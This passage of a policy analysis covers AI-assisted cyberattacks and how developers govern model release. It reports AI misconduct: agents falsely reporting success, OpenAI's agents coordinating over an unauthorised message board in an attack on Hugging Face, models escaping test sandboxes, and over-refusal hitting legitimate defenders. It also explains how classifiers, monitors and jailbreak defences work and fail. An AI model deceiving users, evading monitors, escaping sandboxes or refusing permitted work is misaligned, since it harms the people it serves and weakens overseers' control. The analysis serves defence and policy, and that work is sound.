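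Attackers using ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reported that in October a China-linked group called Vapor Panda used it against more than 200 organisations in less than a fortnight, mainly with a DeepSeek model. A human operator still gave the orders. The security company CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*.

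According to the NCSC, the tools made the attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to operate. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools still add marginal risk if they lead to more successful break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* describes research by the security company Check Point, according to which a campaign can cost as little as a few hundred dollars, although the agents still fail and sometimes falsely report success.

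It is much less clear how much of this harm comes from published weights. An attacker who used a DeepSeek model may have downloaded it or paid for DeepSeek's own hosted service. In the second case, the attack would show that the host's controls were weak. ARTEX also came out only that summer, so the new framework may have contributed as much to the rise in attacks as the models behind it.

Many attackers also used hosted models. The one who targeted South Korean institutions ran Anthropic's Claude Code and xAI's Grok alongside DeepSeek, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online for anyone*. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reported that Amazon found an operation that stole customers' keys to AI services and used them to run its search for more keys. Without open-weight models, some attackers would have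 turned to stolen or resold access. Others might have given up or attacked fewer targets, but nobody has measured how many.

No one has a full count of the misuse either. A host can search its own records for abuse, but no developer sees what happens on a private machine. Investigators learned about the South Korean campaign partly because the attackers had left their prompts and session histories in public folders. More careful criminals would not leave such evidence. The monthly counts could also overstate the growth in attacks, because security companies find more attacks of a new type once they know what to look for.

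The 2024 finding nevertheless needs revising. Kapoor and colleagues looked only at the search for flaws, whereas ARTEX handles most of a break-in, so the cases don't match exactly. But their assumptions about defence have become harder to rely on. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature. Reassuringly, the NCSC's report says ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen.

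### When a low estimate turns out to be wrong

Opponents of publication can argue that publishing a model by mistake would be unusually damaging, because nobody can recall the copies. This argument doesn't require them to show that the marginal risk of today's models is high. ARTEX, which is software and not a model, illustrates the problem. Its developer took down the code in October, but copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition kept circulating. By contrast, a developer that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later.

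Experience with one generation of models is also a poor guide to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it, while the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. An NCSC official cautioned that this did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or go unnoticed by a capable security team.

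The institute had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the result is less worrying for a hosted model, whose users would normally face those safeguards. Attackers could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model of the same ability. In July, researchers told Axios that open-weight models were already approaching the leading hosted ones in hacking ability (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). A good safety record for this year's open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that next year's will be safe.

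Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework cannot determine whether a developer should release a model. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, it leaves out the downsides of not publishing, and it covers only known dangers. Unknown dangers matter more when a developer can't reverse its decision, so it still has some reason to wait even if a careful assessment finds low marginal risk.

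Delaying publication can also do harm that publishing later won't undo. A hospital that goes without a useful model for two years can't go back and treat its patients differently. A published model may also become less dangerous over time, because attackers have little use for it once organisations have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit. There is no equivalent fix for sexualised images, and a generator from 2023 can still be used to hurt someone today. In biology, defences may come too late, as Amodei feared. The irreversibility of publication should therefore count most where defences improve slowly, and less in cybersecurity if organisations make the fixes they already know about.

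## The case for withholding a model or giving it to defenders first

Someone has to find a software flaw before anyone can fix it, and the fix then takes time to write, test and install. A developer that wants to give defenders this time can withhold its model from everyone outside the company instead of selling access to everyone. Or it can open a pre-release window, in which selected defenders have the model and the public does not.

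Withholding a model is simpler than giving it to defenders first, because the developer doesn't have to decide whom to trust. It also gives the developer time to study the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and to build safeguards. But a model that could find dangerous flaws in hospital software doesn't help hospitals while only its developer can use it. Other developers will probably build something similar, and if one of them releases it, defenders will be no better prepared. Supporters of giving defenders early access want them to start using the model before attackers can.

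### Why a head start matters more than equal access

An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it) and use it. The software's maker also has to find the flaw, but then it must write a patch, check that the patch doesn't break anything, and ship it. Customers remain exposed until they install the patch. Because defence takes longer than attack, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues for pre-release windows, in which defenders get a model before its general release.

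The software industry already has a custom that gives defenders a head start. Someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and usually waits 90 days before publishing the details. This works as long as attackers don't find the same flaw in the meantime and can't quickly work out from a patch what it repairs. Landolt and colleagues argued that AI undermines both conditions. People with the same model can find the same flaws independently and cheaply, and the time needed to turn a patch into a working exploit has shrunk from days or weeks to hours.

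If a developer releases a better model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders both speed up, but customers don't install patches any faster. Attackers may therefore do more damage than before. If defenders get the model first, they can use it to find and repair flaws while attackers are still using the previous one.

The argument depends on defenders being able to build protections within a few months. They often can in software, where a patch removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. Dario Amodei expects defences in biology to take years to build, so a few months would achieve little there. A developer worried about pathogens would have to withhold the dangerous abilities for much longer, or block them in a hosted model.

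### Project Glasswing

Anthropic acted on this reasoning on April 7, 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing to give defenders what Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls "a head start". The model was Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

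Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Many had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code.

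The partners used the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider and didn't receive the weights. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped eventually to offer equally capable models with better safeguards.

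By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

Repairs went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, or about 6%,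 but its total apparently includes less serious flaws.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic's explanation was that many of the reports were still within their 90-day period, and that publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. This is a fair reason for secrecy, but it meant that outsiders couldn't check the most impressive numbers when Anthropic published them. The low patch count is a more serious problem for the case for giving defenders early access. Finding flaws first protects nobody until someone repairs them, and a long list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

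On June 2 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people, and forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In October Anthropic moved the programme's members to its Specialized Access tier.

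### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after the launch of Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had similar ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which had no active defences. On April 30, Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

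Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in other tests. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that it scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model develops working exploits, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5. In another test, with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. OpenAI also restricted risky hacking uses in the public version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 therefore narrowed the partners' lead but may not have ended it.

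Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, nine weeks after the launch. A week earlier, it had written that it did not have strong enough safeguards for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It then judged its new safeguards robust enough. When they flagged a question about hacking, an older model answered instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had restricted the technology to a handful of organisations less than three months before it began selling a public version.

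The window therefore has no single closing date. Partners with early access had a few weeks before anyone could buy a rival model of roughly similar ability, and about three months before Anthropic released its own public version. Both periods are short compared with the 6 to 12 months in Anthropic's forecast. The window lasted longer against attackers who couldn't get past the safeguards on those models. The UK institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded its earlier trends for hacking ability, and a developer can't count on a long lead when abilities grow this quickly.

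### What happened to the partners' software

Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, used the public record of software flaws to study what the early access achieved. When a vendor or researcher discloses a flaw, an international database usually records the date and the affected product, and often who found the flaw.

Mosk compared disclosures by 13 Glasswing partners with those by 267 Chinese firms. The 13 were the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The data run from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch. Anthropic doesn't allow Chinese-controlled companies to use its models, so none of the Chinese firms could have joined. Mosk measured how much faster the partners' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms', assuming that both would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

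The partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. Before the launch, an average partner disclosed 29 flaws a month, and the estimate implies about 36 more a month afterward. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%, so the increase wasn't limited to trivial bugs. Published finds by the partners' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, the most direct evidence that the model was responsible.

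Chinese firms are an awkward comparison group because they are mostly much smaller, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened these rules around the launch, but couldn't rule out that the authorities had kept some flaws out of every public database. Anthropic also chose its partners from the largest American software producers, and these firms might have found more flaws in 2026 anyway.

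To check this, Mosk compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China, but only up to May, because some of those firms may have joined the programme in June. The estimated increase was only about 40%, and less certain. This result is more consistent with the comparison with Chinese firms than it seems, because the partners' lead over Chinese firms was also modest in April and May, and most of the growth came from June onwards.

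By then, however, Anthropic had expanded the programme and started selling Fable 5 outside China. Oracle wasn't a launch partner, but its disclosed flaws rose from about 28 per month before the launch to more than 700 per month between June and September. The doubling therefore reflects six months of better access to American models, and only part of that access was exclusive.

Mosk found no slowdown in patching, though more disclosures could have overwhelmed the people who write the patches. The partners fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, an independent programme that passes flaws researchers find to vendors, about as quickly as before. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Makers of Linux systems, who had no access to the model, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for the partners' published flaws.

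These figures cover only fixed and disclosed flaws, so they do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's account of overloaded maintainers. The partners' extra disclosures came to roughly 470 a month, while Anthropic had reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Many of the remaining flaws may still have been waiting for a patch.

Outside researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws in companies' code, also changed where they reported flaws. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, compared with researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China, and were as likely as before to be active in any given month. Mosk concluded that they had moved to code the model hadn't reached, so firms without access may have received some of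 the benefit. But researchers who specialised in partner code each reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

### Did attackers lose ground?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The share they were already exploiting at disclosure fell by about 70%. Mosk was right to call this evidence for a head start "suggestive", though it looks strong.

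Suppose a group of firms discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. The firms then find another 1,200 flaws that no attacker knows about. Attackers still exploit the same 14, now out of 2,200, so the percentage falls by more than half, to 0.6%, without any reduction in attacks.

Mosk found that attackers exploited about 6.5 of the partners' newly disclosed flaws each month within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, but they rule out a doubling.

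It's good news that attackers didn't visibly exploit the extra flaws, since they can also learn from each disclosure where to look. The benefit might also come later, because attackers had probably prepared many of the 2026 attacks before the launch. But so far the evidence shows that early access helped defenders find and fix more flaws, not that it reduced attacks. Mosk also couldn't see whether customers had installed the patches.

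More months of data also won't show whether withholding the model helped. Firms with Mythos Preview found more flaws than firms without it, but the same would probably have been true if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April. The case for a pre-release window depends on what attackers would have done with the model in those months, which nobody observed.

### A model of the release decision

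Landolt and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first by choosing how many weeks to keep a new model from the attacker. The defender and the attacker then compete over a few software flaws for 48 weeks. Each can attempt one step a week, such as finding a flaw or testing a patch, and a better AI model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. After the defender ships a patch, about 11% of users install it each week, so full protection takes nine more weeks.

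Landolt and colleagues estimated that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance per week of finding a given flaw, and then a 26% chance per week of turning it into an exploit. The average wait for each step is one divided by its weekly chance of success, so finding the flaw takes 3.2 weeks and exploiting it takes another 3.8, or about seven weeks in total. The table adds up the waits for a single flaw in the same way, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the older model. For simplicity, it leaves out the attacker's other route, working backwards from a patch.

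| Who has the new model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker is 1.5 weeks ahead |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker is 3.1 weeks ahead |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender is 1.5 weeks ahead |

Giving everyone the new model saves the defender three weeks but saves the attacker more than four. Withholding it from both avoids this but doesn't put the defender ahead. The patch ships first only in the last row, and users still need time to install it.

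In the full game, the laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a cost for each week of delay:

payoff = defender welfare − (delay cost per week × weeks withheld)

The defender's welfare is mostly the damage it suffers, counted as a negative number. One unit is the damage from a week of attacks through one flaw that no user has patched. Each action the defender takes also lowers its welfare slightly. If the laboratory releases Mythos Preview to everyone at once, the defender's welfare is −13.22. Keeping the model from the attacker for 24 weeks raises that figure by 3.48. Subtracting a delay penalty of 0.05 a week (0.05 × 24 = 1.20) leaves a net gain of 2.28. The 24-week window was the best at those settings.

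If the attacker never gets the new model during the 48 weeks, welfare rises to −9.47, a gain of 3.75. The last 24 weeks of delay add only 0.27 of that gain and cost another 1.20. By week 24, the defender has usually shipped the patches and most users have installed them.

### If a rival publishes halfway through

Landolt and colleagues left competition between laboratories to future work, but after GPT-5.5 it's hard to ignore. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in week 12 and attackers can use it freely, the defender's advantage ends that week, whatever the first laboratory does. If the benefit builds up evenly over the 24 weeks, the defender has received half of it by then, or 1.74.

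| What happens | Welfare gain | Delay cost | Net gain over immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-week window, no rival | 3.48 | 1.20 | 2.28 |
| 48-week window, no rival | 3.75 | 2.40 | 1.35 |
| Rival publishes in week 12 and the laboratory releases too | 1.74 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| Rival publishes in week 12 and the laboratory waits until week 24 | 1.74 | 1.20 | 0.54 |

The window is still worthwhile in both cases, but once the rival has published, every further week of waiting harms the laboratory and protects nobody. On the same assumption, if the rival published before about week 8, waiting until week 24 would leave the laboratory worse off than releasing the model immediately.

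The benefit probably builds up unevenly. Since the second 24 weeks add so little, the first 12 may well bring more than half of the 3.48, which would make the rival less damaging. A rival's model may also have safeguards that keep some attackers out, as GPT-5.5 did. But delay would probably cost the laboratory more once customers could buy the same ability elsewhere. A laboratory that expects a rival soon should therefore plan a shorter window and get defenders started quickly.

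### Where the numbers come from

The weekly chances of success are based on a language model's estimates rather than measurements. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read benchmark results and the developers' documentation, then estimated how likely each step was to succeed.

Five characters played by the same model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Real experts would bring different experience and might make different mistakes. Landolt and colleagues tested how their result changed when they varied the estimates, and a pre-release window remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs. But they varied the estimates only as much as the five characters had disagreed, so the test wouldn't reveal an error that all five shared.

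The delay cost of 0.05 has even less evidence behind it. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and picked one from the part of the range where a window of intermediate length is best. The 24-week result therefore depends heavily on this choice, and also on the number of flaws. The best window is 24 weeks with two flaws in the game and 12 weeks with one, while Anthropic's partners were dealing with thousands of flaws.

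The paper's qualitative argument is more convincing than its numbers. If repairs take more steps than attacks and users install patches slowly, defenders gain more from getting a model before attackers do than from getting a better model at the same time as them. The benefit of early access would shrink if companies learned to test and install patches much faster.

### Those left out

The game has a single defender, who gets the model on the first day. In reality, only selected partners get early access, so most defenders wait along with the attackers. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools, but by then it had admitted about 200 organisations.

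Some outsiders still benefit, because when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. That is a good reason to start with companies whose software is widely used. But a hospital also runs specialised programs that no partner makes, and a local water company may use equipment that its supplier stopped updating years ago. Attackers can study the partners' patches for clues to similar flaws in such products. Outside researchers may find some of these flaws first, as Mosk's results suggest, but they have to search without the best tool.

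The exclusion can also follow national borders. Mosk compared Anthropic's rules to an export control, because they kept Chinese and Russian firms out regardless of whether those firms wanted the model for defence. People outside those countries also use these firms' products. The comparison group included Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker TP-Link. Anthropic may have good reasons for the restriction, but it leaves flaws in software and devices used around the world.

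These problems get worse if the early-access period is longer or if fewer defenders are admitted. Admitting more defenders would help, but each new member might misuse the model or let an intruder reach it through a stolen account. A programme that grows to thousands of members also becomes hard to distinguish from an ordinary hosted service with careful vetting.

### A withheld model still runs

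A withheld model can still do harm from inside the company, where the developer tests it and may also use it to write code or run experiments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* how OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days through an unauthorised message board in the July attack on Hugging Face.

A pre-release window keeps outside attackers away from a model, but does nothing about this kind of failure. It could prolong the danger if the developer assumes that an unreleased model is not yet risky and puts off the monitoring and isolation it would require for a public launch. Giving selected partners access has one advantage over withholding the model from everyone, because they might notice strange behaviour that the developer had missed. But partners see only how the model behaves in their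 own work. Outsiders can learn what it does on the developer's machines only from what the developer tells them or lets investigators see.

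## Do the controls on a hosted model hold?

A developer that opens a hosted model to the public can no longer choose each user, so it relies on checks on customers and on each request. How well these checks work depends on what the user wants, because getting one dangerous answer from a model is a different task from collecting enough answers to copy it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer pastes a web server's code into Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and asks it to find a flaw and write a working exploit.

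A customer of a hosted model first needs an account, which usually takes an email address and a payment card, and sometimes a government ID. These checks keep out some people the developer has already banned, and they link every request to an account the developer can close. They don't reveal what anyone intends to do, and they fail when somebody uses a stolen or rented account. The customer also has to accept terms of use that forbid breaking into other people's systems. These terms restrain only people who intend to follow them, but they give the developer grounds for cutting off anyone who breaks them.

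The request then goes through classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. A classifier on the input can block a plain request for an exploit before the model responds, and one on the output can catch a dangerous answer to a question that looked harmless. Neither can detect who owns the target server, so a thief's request looks the same as one from a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems.

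The model is also trained to refuse some requests. It can consider the whole conversation, which helps if the customer mentioned earlier that the server belongs to a rival. But it usually has only the customer's word to rely on, and training doesn't make it refuse consistently. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saw "some noticeable slippage" in the new models' scores on Anthropic's safeguard tests, though most were still very high.

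If a classifier flags the exploit request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it in Fable's place. Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A customer whose innocent question is flagged still gets a usable answer. The arrangement is safe only as long as the older model can't do serious damage itself. OpenAI also reroutes some risky requests to a fallback model and blocks or slows others.

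Anthropic normally stores each request for 30 days, whatever happens to it, and runs automated checks for patterns across many requests. These checks can expose a customer who has split an attack into harmless-looking questions, which a check on one request at a time would miss. But by then the customer has some of the answers. If a review confirms the misuse, Anthropic can suspend the account, but it can't take back an exploit. The customer may also open another account under a different name.

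### Why a good filter mostly flags innocent requests

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter is awkward to use. Suppose a host receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Harmful requests | Innocent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 50,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9,950,000 |

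Only about one flagged request in 530 is harmful. At five minutes each, reviewing all the flagged requests would take one person more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of full-time work. Suspending every flagged customer would punish thousands of innocent people. This is a good reason to pass flagged requests to a weaker model, since a customer flagged by mistake then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of losing their account.

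Even if the filter wrongly flagged a tenth as many requests, it would still flag about 5,000 innocent ones, more than 50 for every harmful one it caught. Catching all 100 harmful requests would stop five more attacks but would not reduce the number of innocent requests flagged.

The mistakes also fall mostly on people who work in the filtered subjects. Someone who analyses malicious software, for example, may trigger a cybersecurity filter all day. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model. A biologist could therefore lose most of the benefit of Fable despite the low average.

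Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. Help Net Security reported that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks it eliminated were mistakes, which fits the arithmetic above.

A developer can also use information that isn't in the request, such as who sent it. Suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 innocent flagged requests come from security professionals. If the developer vets these people and relaxes the filter for them, it removes four-fifths of the false alarms and can keep the filter strict for everyone else. But a criminal who gets through the vetting, or steals a vetted account, also faces a weaker filter.

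### One model behind several sets of safeguards

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strict safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone. Organisations that pass a verification programme in one of those fields can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. In cybersecurity, the customer's tier determines how loose they are.

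Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the public models' safeguards "block most cyber work", although customers can still use those models to review code and repair known problems. OpenAI started a similar programme with automated identity checks in February 2026, and in August gave it two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and in OpenAI's guide to Daybreak.

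| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Identity or business verification; for organisations, multi-factor login and access keys replaced at least weekly | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks | Evidence of a testing team's work, background checks, company-controlled devices; up to 75 users | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
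| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government, on top of the Red Team security rules; up to 25 users | High-risk tests of those systems |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations and individual adults | Review of the applicant; for individuals, an identity check and a physical security key | Fewer refusals from some general models in defensive work |
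| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses | Separate approval and stronger verification | Fewer refusals in authorised attacks, and GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model |

Anthropic mainly changes the safeguards around one model, while OpenAI also trains special models for security work. OpenAI launched the latest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5, and businesses with Daybreak Red need further approval to use it. Daybreak Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, so Blue members who want fewer refusals have to use an older model.

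Anthropic tested how much its access tiers change what a customer can do by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated hacking operations (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). With the public safeguards, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards interrupted 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards interrupted none, and the model completed 34.

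A Red Team customer therefore has nearly the full ability of the model for this kind of work. Anthropic still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise it relies on admitting the right people and noticing if one of them misbehaves. Established testing firms can qualify with a public record of past security work. A smaller firm without such a record has to show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and evidence of recent work. Few lone criminals could produce all that, but a government's front company probably could.

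Stolen accounts are a more ordinary danger, which explains much of the paperwork about passwords and devices. An access key that expires within a week is less useful to a thief than a permanent one. From December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys even for Defense Access. The host's own checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed the affected individuals from Daybreak Blue, and asked them to apply again. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

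Anthropic sometimes limits what customers can do with a model instead of limiting who can use it. Businesses outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. A customer who can only ask for a scan has fewer ways to misuse the model than one who can ask it anything. However, an attacker can still use a scan to find flaws in somebody else's code.

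### How much effort a bypass takes

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Attackers would most want a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of forbidden request.

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak. They spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one. In another test, an outside partner made harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

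Nobody in that programme found a bypass in the 1,000 hours, which shows only that those testers needed more time or different skills. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic believed the discovery of a jailbreak had prompted the government order that took Fable off the market days after its launch. The reported jailbreak may have been much narrower than a universal one, but it is still a reason not to treat a clean test as proof that the safeguards will hold once millions of people can try them.

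Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The repair therefore took less than three weeks. It may have taken much less, because Anthropic also had to satisfy the government before bringing the model back.

The protection from a filter that blocks 99% of attempts depends on how often an attacker can try. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the host closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is about 10%. A filter that occasionally fails can therefore be quite strong if the developer watches for repeated attempts and attackers can't keep opening accounts. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to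 make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

Government testers keep finding weaknesses too. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic built for earlier models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the system. Under its rapid-response process, OpenAI reproduces each newly discovered jailbreak, fixes it, and adds it to later tests. But OpenAI warned that no evaluation can cover every multi-step attack.

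These results give hosting limited support. Skilled testers get through, so the controls don't keep everyone out. But when a host improves a classifier, the change reaches every user at once, including the attacker, who can't keep the old version. Most public figures on how much effort a bypass takes come from developers themselves, and some of their tests are less demanding than real attacks. In one, Fable 5's classifiers stopped all progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody in the test was trying to evade them.

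### Agents that work for days

An agent may send thousands of requests while it works on a single job, whereas the hypothetical customer with the web server sent only one. Mythos 5 spent more than a week on genomics research with little human help, and the 5.2 models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

Whether a long job is harmful is hard to judge from its individual steps. Listing the machines on a network and checking which software each one runs are routine maintenance, but an attacker also does both before a break-in. A monitor has to connect actions that may be days apart, and if it works from a summary of the job, the summary may leave out the detail that would reveal the attack.

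False alarms also accumulate over a long job. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests and an agent makes 500 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. Wrongly stopping an agent on its fourth day also wastes more work than wrongly refusing a question. A developer could wait for several warnings before acting, but an attacker's agent would keep working in the meantime. Human review also causes delay, and a reviewer who takes a day to reply gives the agent a day to finish.

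The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed that a host has to monitor the model's conduct as well as the user's. A customer who gives an agent a legitimate task may not know that, a few days later, it has started doing something else.

Training can reduce the risk. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed test environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. However, the 5.2 models also said they suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported.

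### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gets around reproduction controls without a break-in. Each question the distiller asks can be harmless, so filters that look for dangerous topics don't detect the copying.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. Most were about coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

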